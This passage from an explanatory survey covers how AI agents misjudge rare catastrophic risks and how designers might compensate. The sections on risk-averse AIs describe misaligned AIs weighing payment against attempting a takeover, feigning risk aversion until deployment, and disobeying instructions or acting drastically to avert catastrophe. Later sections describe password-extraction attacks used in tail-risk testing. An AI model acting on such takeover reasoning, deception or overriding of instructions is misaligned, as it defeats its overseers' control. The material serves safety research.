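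Deletion therefore affects a base policy and a world model differently. A quantilizer never takes an action that its base policy omits. The designers want this for Shortcut, but if the base policy omits the stop button, the quantilizer can't protect itself. In a language model, top-p sampling would remove both kinds of action.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

KL regularization can fail even when the base policy is perfect. Errors in the reward are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, then for any KL limit, however small, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with no more true value than the base policy.

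Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³, and the agent raises it to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to its average reward. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. At larger t, the agent exploits bigger errors less often, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the probability of an error fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of close to 10 nats at any large t.

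*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) responds to this result by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large increases in probability. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of Σ Q(a)²/D(a). As the order rises towards infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio Q(a)/D(a). For a quantilizer, this logarithm is at most ln(1/q). The table applies these measures to the example.

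| Size of error exploited | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Logarithm of the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 1 million | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 29.9 |

Exploiting the larger error counts as a smaller departure from the trusted policy by KL divergence, but a larger one by the other two measures. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, and that best-of-n sampling also stays under control. In their experiments, higher Rényi orders reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL regularization did.

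A strict limit on the ratio bounds the harm, but it does not ensure that the agent achieves anything. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that, much like a quantilizer, picks at random among actions whose reward is above a threshold. They assumed that errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value does. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the agent's actions falls back to that of the base policy, since nearly every action that passes the threshold does so because of error in its reward. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and true value is unbounded, the average true value rises without limit.

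Existing reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best example scored about 2 points above average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, their search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. KL regularization still helps in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with regularization than without it.

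Designers could also cap the reward to make it light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as they are in the stock market. A trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

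## Training agents to be risk-averse

Developers could also make an agent cautious by shaping its preferences. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to treat resources such as money and computing power as having diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. This is meant as a failsafe in case an AI turns out misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might gain enormously by taking over the world, but if it were sufficiently risk-averse, it would prefer a likely small payment to a less likely takeover.

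### The price of cooperation

A risk-neutral AI would be extremely expensive to pay. If it gave a takeover a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with a utility function such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. The utility of $100 is 0.63 and the utility of $1,000 is 0.99995. No amount of wealth raises it above 1. An AI with this function accepts the same bets whether it is rich or poor, so it doesn't become bolder as its savings grow.

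Suppose the AI believes a takeover has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with $0. It also believes people have only a 51% chance of paying what they promise. The takeover has an expected utility of about 0.5, however large the prize. An offer of $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. For an AI that discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

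More risk aversion is not always better. An AI with a coefficient of risk aversion much higher than 0.01 would rather steal $10 with 99% probability than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI with a coefficient of 0.000001 would still make a deal, but the payment would have to be about $3.94 million.

In general, let P be the AI's probability of being paid if it cooperates, S its probability of succeeding if it rebels, and α the coefficient of risk aversion. If the prize for a successful takeover is very large, the AI cooperates when the payment x satisfies

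x > (1/α) × ln(P / (P − S))

This has a solution only if P is greater than S. With P = 0.95 and S = 0.90, the logarithm is ln(19), and about $295 is enough.

### When the AI underestimates failure

Both probabilities in this formula are the AI's own estimates, so the safeguard depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to fail. Suppose the true chance of failure is 10% and P stays at 0.95.

| AI's estimate of its chance of failure | Size of underestimate | Payment needed |
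|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | $295 |
| 7% | 1.4 times | $387 |
| 6% | 1.7 times | $456 |
| 5% | 2 times | No payment is enough |
| 1% | 10 times | No payment is enough |
| 0 | deletion | No payment is enough |

The tolerated underestimate is a factor of just under two. Offering more money doesn't raise it, because the same limit on utility that makes this AI cheap to pay also means that the first $1,000 provides nearly all the utility it can get from money.

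Greater trust would help. If the AI were 99% sure of being paid, it could underestimate its chance of failure by a factor of almost ten and still cooperate. Savings would also help if the AI would lose them in a failed takeover. An AI with $800 that it was certain to keep by cooperating would have a utility of at least 0.9997 if it cooperated, so it could underestimate its chance of failure by a factor of about 300. But if it rounded that chance down to zero, it would treat the larger prize as certain and prefer it to any smaller payment.

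Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs may be too confident of success for any deal to work. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, including earlier versions of the same AI during training. A weaker AI should recognise that its training might fail, that an apparent opportunity might be a test, and that monitors might be watching. It could also be very confident of payment, because the sums are small and people could build a long record of paying them. People could then pay it to reveal any misalignment and help align its more powerful successors.

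This is a good reply if an AI's confidence roughly follows its ability, but an overconfident AI might refuse every deal long before it was strong enough to win.

### Why Shortcut is different

CARA does much better on Shortcut if the payoffs are in dollars and the agent itself bears the loss. The utility of −$10,000 is 1 − e¹⁰⁰, or about −2.7 × 10⁴³, so the agent refuses Shortcut unless its model gives the disaster a probability below about 4 in 10⁴⁶. It can underestimate the disaster's probability by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴² and still refuse, compared with about 1,000 for CVaR over the worst 1% of cases. It still takes Shortcut if its model gives the disaster zero probability.

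The two cases differ because CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. A failed takeover leaves the AI with $0, which is at most 1 unit of utility below the best possible result, whereas a large enough debt can reduce utility by any amount. Risk aversion also protects only the AI's own resources. If other people bore the loss from Shortcut, the AI would choose Shortcut even with a perfect world model, unless its goals or pay depended on what happened to those people.

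Thornley and MacAskill illustrate a problem with such extreme sensitivity to losses by imagining an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. They acknowledge that such an AI might disobey instructions that seemed to raise the risk of a catastrophe, or even do something drastic to prevent one.

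They reply that payment lets the AI soften a catastrophe, which it values almost as much as preventing one. If it were more than 90% sure that it would be paid and could spend the money even in a catastrophe, it would accept instructions that raised the risk about tenfold. But when the initial risk is very low, an instruction could raise it a thousandfold, and they concede they have not completely solved this problem. They advise developers not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

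### Tests with stated odds

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope its caution carried over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built the RiskAverseOOD benchmark to test this. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

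| Training method | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | About 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | About 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

Such small gambles produced a large change, but the best versions still failed to cooperate about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

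Each prompt in the benchmark gives the probabilities, so the benchmark measures the model's attitude to risk rather than its ability to estimate risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one question, in which the model has $70,000 and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, it loses all its money.

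A risk-neutral agent takes the second gamble. The target CARA agent takes the first, because losing $70,000 is so bad for it that it picks the gamble with the lower chance of loss, 14% instead of 22%. If it had to estimate these chances itself and estimated the second gamble's chance of loss at 13%, it would choose the second gamble. Underestimating that chance by a factor of about 1.6 is therefore enough to reverse its choice, and a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that the agent could avoid this error.

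Dhoot and colleagues tried to instil risk aversion as a character trait. They wrote a first-person description of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, put it in the prompt of one copy of a model, and trained a second copy, which did not see the description, to respond like the first. They tested four models on new formats, such as using a software tool or dividing up a budget. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the benchmark's own format. On the two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. All four character-trained models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

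One of the new formats replaced the numbers with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". This is closer to an ordinary decision, but the researchers were still telling the model the odds. Ge and colleagues found that many models choose differently when they have to learn the odds from past payoffs.

Without special training, recent models seem to be moving away from risk aversion. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller guaranteed amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral in their test. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and remained more risk-averse. All their gambles had even odds, and they recommend testing very small chances of extreme outcomes next. They also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what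 it does as an agent.

### Do agents know when they will fail?

The best available evidence on how AIs estimate their own chances of success comes from coding tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks, then asked each to review the finished work and estimate the probability that it was correct. The last two columns of the table treat these figures as chances of a successful takeover and apply the payment formula with P = 0.95.

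| Model | Average prediction | Actual success | Payment needed, using the prediction | Payment needed, using the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | $147 | $46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | $167 | $27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | $103 | $34 |

Overconfidence of this size raises the required payments three- to sixfold, but they are still small. Near-certainty is a much bigger problem. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chances averaged 99% before any work began. An AI that confident would reject any payment, however large, unless it was more than 99% sure of receiving it. The earlier estimate is also the more relevant one, because an AI would have to decide whether to rebel before seeing how the attempt was going.

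Averages can also hide dangerous individual cases. Across all models and methods, the models gave themselves at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of their predictions on tasks they failed. On 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed before starting on whether they would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Asking the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

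Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how such estimates affect decisions. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could solve about half of them. Every model's predicted success rate stayed above 50%, even after it saw its own failures. The models chose approximately rationally given these estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many bad contracts.

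Risk aversion can partly compensate for underweighting low-probability outcomes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. But it had several failures to learn from, each costing only $1. An AI considering a takeover would have no comparable record of attempts.

Estimates made during a task aren't reliably better. In a separate test by Barkan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through software tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident as it worked, until its average estimate was below its success rate. But its confidence fell on the tasks it solved as well as on those it failed.

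Small models may be almost unable to predict at the start of a task whether they will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two untrained Qwen2.5 models on simulated household tasks. Their confidence at the first step separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance. When the researchers made the smaller model always choose its most likely output, its stated confidence was exactly 50% at the first step of every task.

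Developers have since released stronger models than any in these three studies, and Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence was falling from one Claude model to the next. Writing code is also very different from trying to take over the world. Still, the results show that an AI can make choices that are sensible given its estimates of its own success, even when those estimates are badly wrong. Training its attitude to risk would not by itself correct them.

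Overconfidence helps safety in one way, because an AI that can't tell which actions will fail is more likely to be caught. Better calibration would make an AI easier to pay off, but also better at judging when a takeover would work.

### Training on real outcomes

Thornley and MacAskill recognise that an AI trained on stated odds might be risk-averse at a roulette table but not when it considers rebellion, where the odds are unclear. They propose adding real payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers would set the payments so that each point of reward raised the AI's utility by the same amount. If that amount was 0.1, the AI would receive about $11 for the first point and about $69 for the ninth, because a richer AI needs more money for the same gain in utility.

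The policy with the highest expected reward would then also have the highest expected utility. Nobody would need to know the AI's probabilities, because its rewards would depend on what happened. An AI that overrated its chances would tend to receive less reward, so training should push it towards better choices. For pass-or-fail tasks, developers could let the AI bet on its own success.

This addresses the estimation problem more directly than a benchmark with stated odds, but only for failures that occur during training. Rare failures may not come up, and a real takeover attempt never would. The AI would have to apply what it had learned about its limits on ordinary tasks to a situation it had never faced.

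A misaligned AI might also pretend to be risk-averse until its developers deploy it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is simple enough to learn early, perhaps before an AI is capable of such deception. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. This result shows that a model can learn the behaviour quickly, but not that the behaviour would survive later training or a real opportunity to gain power.

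There is a stronger reply to the worry that outsiders could outbid the developers. If the AI thought the developers' $394 had a 51% chance of arriving and an outsider's offer had at most a 50% chance, it would choose the $394 even if the outsider offered the whole universe. But this protection also depends on the AI's probability estimates, and an outsider who could persuade it that payment was certain would not need to offer much.

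## Correcting the agent's estimates from outside

Training an agent to be risk-averse does not change its probability estimates. Designers can instead keep the decision rule and correct the probabilities it uses, based on evidence of how often such estimates are wrong.

### A floor for model error

Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the analysis is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, the full probability is

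P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The chance of disaster through a flaw is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate of 1 in a billion. In Ord and colleagues' example, the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the total is about 1 in a million.

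The second term sets a minimum for the estimate even if the analysis gives the disaster zero probability, so it can correct deletion. The designers don't need to know how the disaster would happen, but they do need some idea of how bad it would be.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every flaw leads to a retraction. They also describe a 1999 safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, in which physicists put the risk that it would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

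The argument was flawed because it treated the world's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this, and their estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for flaws tends to raise an extremely low estimate, because practically any other value would be higher. This is their reply to the objection that such allowances should lower estimates as often as they raise them.

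### Choosing the floor and the rule together

With a floor of 1 in 100,000, Shortcut has an expected value of about 1.9, so a plain maximiser still takes it. An agent that uses CVaR over the worst 1% refuses, because under that rule Shortcut breaks even at a floor of about one in a million. The table shows the minimum flaw rate the designers would have to assume for each rule to refuse Shortcut, if the agent's model leaves out the disaster and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1%.

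| Rule | Choice with a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 | Lowest flaw rate at which the agent refuses Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 1% | Routine | 1 in 10,000 |
| Plain maximiser | Shortcut | 1 in 100 |
| Tail discounting, threshold 1 in 10,000 | Shortcut | About 1 in 50 |
| Impact penalty with a weight of 2 | Shortcut | 1 in 20 |
| Value at risk at 1% | Shortcut | No flaw rate is enough |

The table also assumes that a flaw could make only Shortcut dangerous. If Routine had the same floor, its CVaR would be about −9 and Shortcut's about −8. The agent would then do nothing, provided that doing nothing was certain to be safe. It would choose Routine only if Routine's chance of disaster given a flaw was below about 1 in 1,000. The designers therefore have to judge which action would be more dangerous if their analysis were wrong.

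One objection to setting a floor on the probability of disaster for every action is that it would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This avoids paralysis, but the agent then chooses by ordinary reward and takes Shortcut. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sets the objection aside because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer in a public debate about AI, but it does not help us choose a floor for an agent whose own estimate is one in a billion.

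The floor can be too low. If the designers assumed a flaw rate ten times too small, the CVaR agent would still refuse Shortcut, but only by a small margin. Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, their corrected estimate would fall only about tenfold.

The agent could also remove the floor by learning. Suppose it starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the analysis is flawed and Shortcut ends in disaster 1% of the time. Each safe use of Shortcut slightly lowers that probability. After 230 safe uses, its estimated probability of disaster falls below one in a million, and the CVaR agent accepts Shortcut. At the true risk of 1 in 1,000, there is a 79% chance that 230 uses in a row will be safe. The mistake is to treat the 1% as known, because a flawed analysis could also hide a smaller risk that takes longer to appear.

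### Contaminated and fat-tailed beliefs

Robust statistics, which studies methods that still work when some assumptions are wrong, has a version of the floor that needs only one number. In 1964, Peter Huber proposed that a model might be right with probability 1 − ε and that anything at all might be true otherwise. The resulting set of distributions, called ε-contamination, is

P = (1 − ε) × P̂ + ε × Q

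where P̂ is the model and Q can be any distribution. A worst-case planner puts all of Q on the disaster, which amounts to setting Ord and colleagues' chance of disaster given a flaw to 100%. If the model has deleted the disaster, the effect is the same as with an unrestricted total-variation set of radius ε. Shortcut stays ahead of Routine unless the designers choose a smaller ε for Routine, perhaps because people have tested it more thoroughly.

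In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that beliefs about a poorly understood risk should have fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly. Suppose an agent has seen ten normally distributed losses and estimates the chance that the next one will be five standard deviations above the average. If it treats the average and standard deviation of its sample as exact, it gets about 3 in 10 million. If it accounts for the possible error in estimating them from ten observations, it gets about 1 in 2,000.

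Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that if utility falls steeply enough as losses grow, a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite, and no price is too high for protection. The CARA agents that Thornley and MacAskill recommend would have this problem, because CARA utility falls exponentially as losses grow, while the probability of a loss falls only as a power of its size. The agents would value every action with such a tail at minus infinity, so they could not rank these actions.

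William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only with very fat tails, strong risk aversion and a society that cannot learn and act in time. His reply is persuasive for slow problems such as climate change, where people can change course, but less so for a sudden, irreversible accident. Capping the loss also keeps the value finite, but the agent's choice may then depend mainly on where the designers set the cap.

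Fat tails don't help with Shortcut if the agent has seen only safe trials. Each of those trials returned exactly +2, so their standard deviation is zero, and it stays zero after allowing for a proportional error.

### Calibrating on comparable cases

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces the agent's stated uncertainty with its record of errors. The designers score each past case by how far the actual loss exceeded the agent's prediction, then use the scores to set a safety margin. If the margin equals the largest of 999 scores, a new case's score has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it, because the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000. With fewer than 999 cases, no finite margin can guarantee this. The designers would need 9,999 cases for a guarantee of 1 in 10,000, which is about the rate at which a plain maximiser breaks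 even on Shortcut.

The guarantee holds even if the agent is badly overconfident, because larger errors in the record produce a larger margin. But it holds only on average over the sets of cases the designers might have collected. With a set of 999 cases, there is a 37% chance that more than 1 in 1,000 future cases will exceed the margin, and a 5% chance that more than 3 in 1,000 will. The guarantee also averages over types of action. If one case in 1,000 involved a particular type, every case of that type could exceed the margin without violating the guarantee.

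The new case must also be comparable with the old ones, meaning that the 1,000 cases could equally well have come in any order. A new type of action does not meet this condition. Neither does an action the agent picked because its predicted loss was the lowest of many, since picking this way tends to select actions whose losses the model underestimates.

The designers can't tell from the calculation when cases stop being comparable. Some versions widen the margin after each error, but like Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty, they respond only after a loss.

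### Extrapolating from near misses

Analysts use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of events more extreme than any in the record. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a flood wall when the record is much shorter than the time between the worst floods. For a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold follow one family of curves, so an analyst can fit a curve from that family to the largest observations and extend it beyond them.

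The method works only if the threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold and future extremes come from the same process as past ones. Even then, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose 1 observation in 100 exceeds 4 and 1 in 1,000 exceeds 6. An exponential tail through these two points gives about a 1-in-10-billion chance of exceeding 20. A power law through the same points gives about a 1-in-a-million chance, 10,000 times higher.

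Extreme value theory also needs observations that vary. It can't extrapolate from a thousand identical results from Shortcut, but if Shortcut took a robot past a ledge, the designers could record how close the robot came to the ledge each time.

Erik Jones and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes the method. Testers score each prompt by how close the model comes to failing, for example by the probability that its answer is harmful. When they plot the highest scores on a suitable scale against the logarithm of their rarity, the points often lie close to a straight line. They extend this line to forecast the highest score among the many more prompts the model will receive in deployment.

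Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They prove that the error has several parts. With the usual settings, random noise tends to make the forecast too high, which gives some accidental protection. A tail heavier than exponential makes it too low, as does a rare type of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test set. This last error can be very large, yet the forecast may still look precise because the scores in the test set can fit the line well.

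### Searching for rare failures

Testers can also deliberately make failures more common and then correct for it, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose they set a simulator to produce Shortcut's disaster in 10% of runs instead of 0.1%. If they count each disaster as one hundredth of a disaster, the estimate is still correct on average, and its typical error after 1,000 runs is about 10% of the true probability, compared with about 100% for 1,000 ordinary runs. The hard part is finding which conditions make failure more likely.

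In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for an agent's rare failures using data from earlier versions of it, which failed more often. One agent controlled a simulated human body and fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding even one fall, more than they had used to train the agent. They trained a network on the earlier versions' falls to predict which starting positions were risky, and with its predictions they typically found a fall after 33 attempts. The median speed-up was 3,100 times for this agent and 198 times in a driving simulator.

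Measuring the failure rate was harder than finding one failure. The method needed 15,000 attempts with the simulated body to have a 95% chance of estimating the rate within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000. The method relies on the final agent's failures being related to those of earlier versions. If the agent has learned a new way to fail, the predictor may direct the tests elsewhere, and the estimated rate will usually be too low.

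More recent work applies these ideas to language models, which choose their words partly at random and so can fail on a prompt they have handled safely thousands of times. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note that safety training often makes undesirable answers improbable without removing them, so failures that testers almost never see can still occur once many people use a model.

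Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. They also altered the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected their estimates for the change. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. Innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

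In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied events as rare as one in a billion. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, which let them check their estimates against accurate reference values. They trained a copy of the model to produce the word more often and again corrected for the change. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, ordinary sampling took on average more than 800 times as much computation as this method, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, about 95% of estimates for such rare events were within a factor of 15 of the true value.

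### When the search misses a route to failure

Importance sampling is correct on average, but almost every individual estimate can be far too low, so the average is little use to someone who runs the test once. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million and can happen in two ways, a familiar one that accounts for 1% of cases and an unfamiliar one that accounts for the rest. The testers' altered model fails in the familiar way 10% of the time, but in the unfamiliar way only once in a million. In about 999 of every 1,000 tests of 1,000 samples each, the testers will see only the familiar failure and estimate the probability at about 1 in 100 million, which is a hundredfold underestimate. In the remaining test, they will estimate it at about 1 in 1,000.

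The standard check measures how evenly the corrections are spread across the samples. In this example, it would show nothing wrong in the 999 tests that came out too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can't certify coverage of failures that never appeared in the samples.

An altered model can also be too closely tied to one definition of failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It pauses the model partway through its answers, continues more of those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. In one test, the researchers estimated the probability of a toxic story, then lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which made the event more than six times as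 common. When they reused the same samples to estimate the new probability, the two rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low, while the errors of the four versions of their own method ranged from 1% to 14%.

Estimates also depend on the choice of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model to define a random distribution of prompts, then estimated how often other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would give excessively long answers. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the results varied substantially with the model that defined the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

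Methods for language models estimate how often a model produces output that a classifier or written rule counts as a failure. They can't estimate the chance that an apparently harmless action leads to disaster. If the classifier rated Shortcut as safe, the estimated failure rate would be zero no matter how often the agent took it.

### Training agents to fail predictably

Deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, so Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to extrapolate from milder ones. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can predict its worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that the forecast becomes more accurate.

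One training method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It uses the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, compares the forecast with the actual scores, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. About 1 prompt in 300 was an especially effective attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This method reduced the squared error of the forecast about sixtyfold, while training the model only to leak less reduced it less than sixfold. Both methods greatly lowered the highest probability of a leak.

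In a gridworld with rare traps, the new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, and ordinary training for reward reduced it 15-fold. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast for its past errors, the reductions were 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training. On the toxic user prompts, a version of the new method that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error 3.2-fold and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

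A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and always used the same split, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that works by raising a risk score.

The experiments do not show that this training would work for types of failure left out of it. The simulated deployments contained the rare attacks and traps. The trained language models also had at most 8 billion parameters. A model might also lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score in the password experiment covered only the first word of the answer, so a trained model could have leaked the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each version of a larger model. The original version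 leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained version in none.

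## Limits that do not use the agent's probabilities

Even a corrected estimate can be too low. Designers can also limit what an agent is able to do, so that a bad estimate does less damage.

A limit that does not use the agent's probabilities has to rely on some other assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and it can't go back after trying one. No learning method can guarantee a good result in this problem unless the designers add an assumption, for example that mistakes are reversible or that the agent can ask someone who knows.

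### Caps on exposure

Suppose the designers ensure that no single action can turn out more than L worse than the agent expected. If the agent's model omits an outcome with a true probability of p, the agent overvalues the action by at most pL. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of p.

If the designers cap the loss from Shortcut's disaster at 100, Shortcut's true value is 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 100, or about 1.9. An agent that has deleted the disaster values Shortcut at 2, so its error falls from about 10 to about 0.1. Shortcut also becomes the better choice, as it would with any cap below about 1,000. With a cap of 5,000, Shortcut is worth about −3. The agent would still be wrong to take it, but compared with Routine it would lose about 4 per decision instead of 9.

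A cap of 100 would not make Shortcut worthwhile if the disaster happened one time in ten, because Shortcut would be worth about −8 again. But the agent would probably have a disaster within its first few dozen uses. If the designers withdrew Shortcut after the first disaster, the total loss from disasters would be at most 100, whatever the true probability was. This bound applies to one agent acting one step at a time. If 1,000 copies took Shortcut on the same day and a single cause affected them all, they could lose 100,000 before anyone reacted, so the designers would also need a cap on the combined loss.

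A cap works only if something other than the agent's judgement enforces it. For example, an account that holds 100 and has no overdraft limits financial losses to 100. An instruction to avoid any action that might lose more than 100 doesn't enforce that limit, because an agent that has deleted the disaster from its world model expects no loss. Capping the loss in the reward function is worse, because even an agent with a perfect world model would then value Shortcut at about 1.9 and take it, while the real loss remained 10,000. Insurance caps the owner's loss but not the total, since the insurer pays the rest. There is often no practical way to enforce a cap on injuries, leaked secrets or harm to third parties.

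### Permitted actions and reversible steps

A list of forbidden actions won't stop the agent from taking Shortcut if nobody thought to forbid it. A list of permitted actions is safer because it also excludes actions that nobody considered. If Shortcut is not on that list, the agent can't take it, whatever its model predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that tool permissions help to identify where a software agent gains the authority to act on a prediction. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if its model predicts that deletion is harmless.

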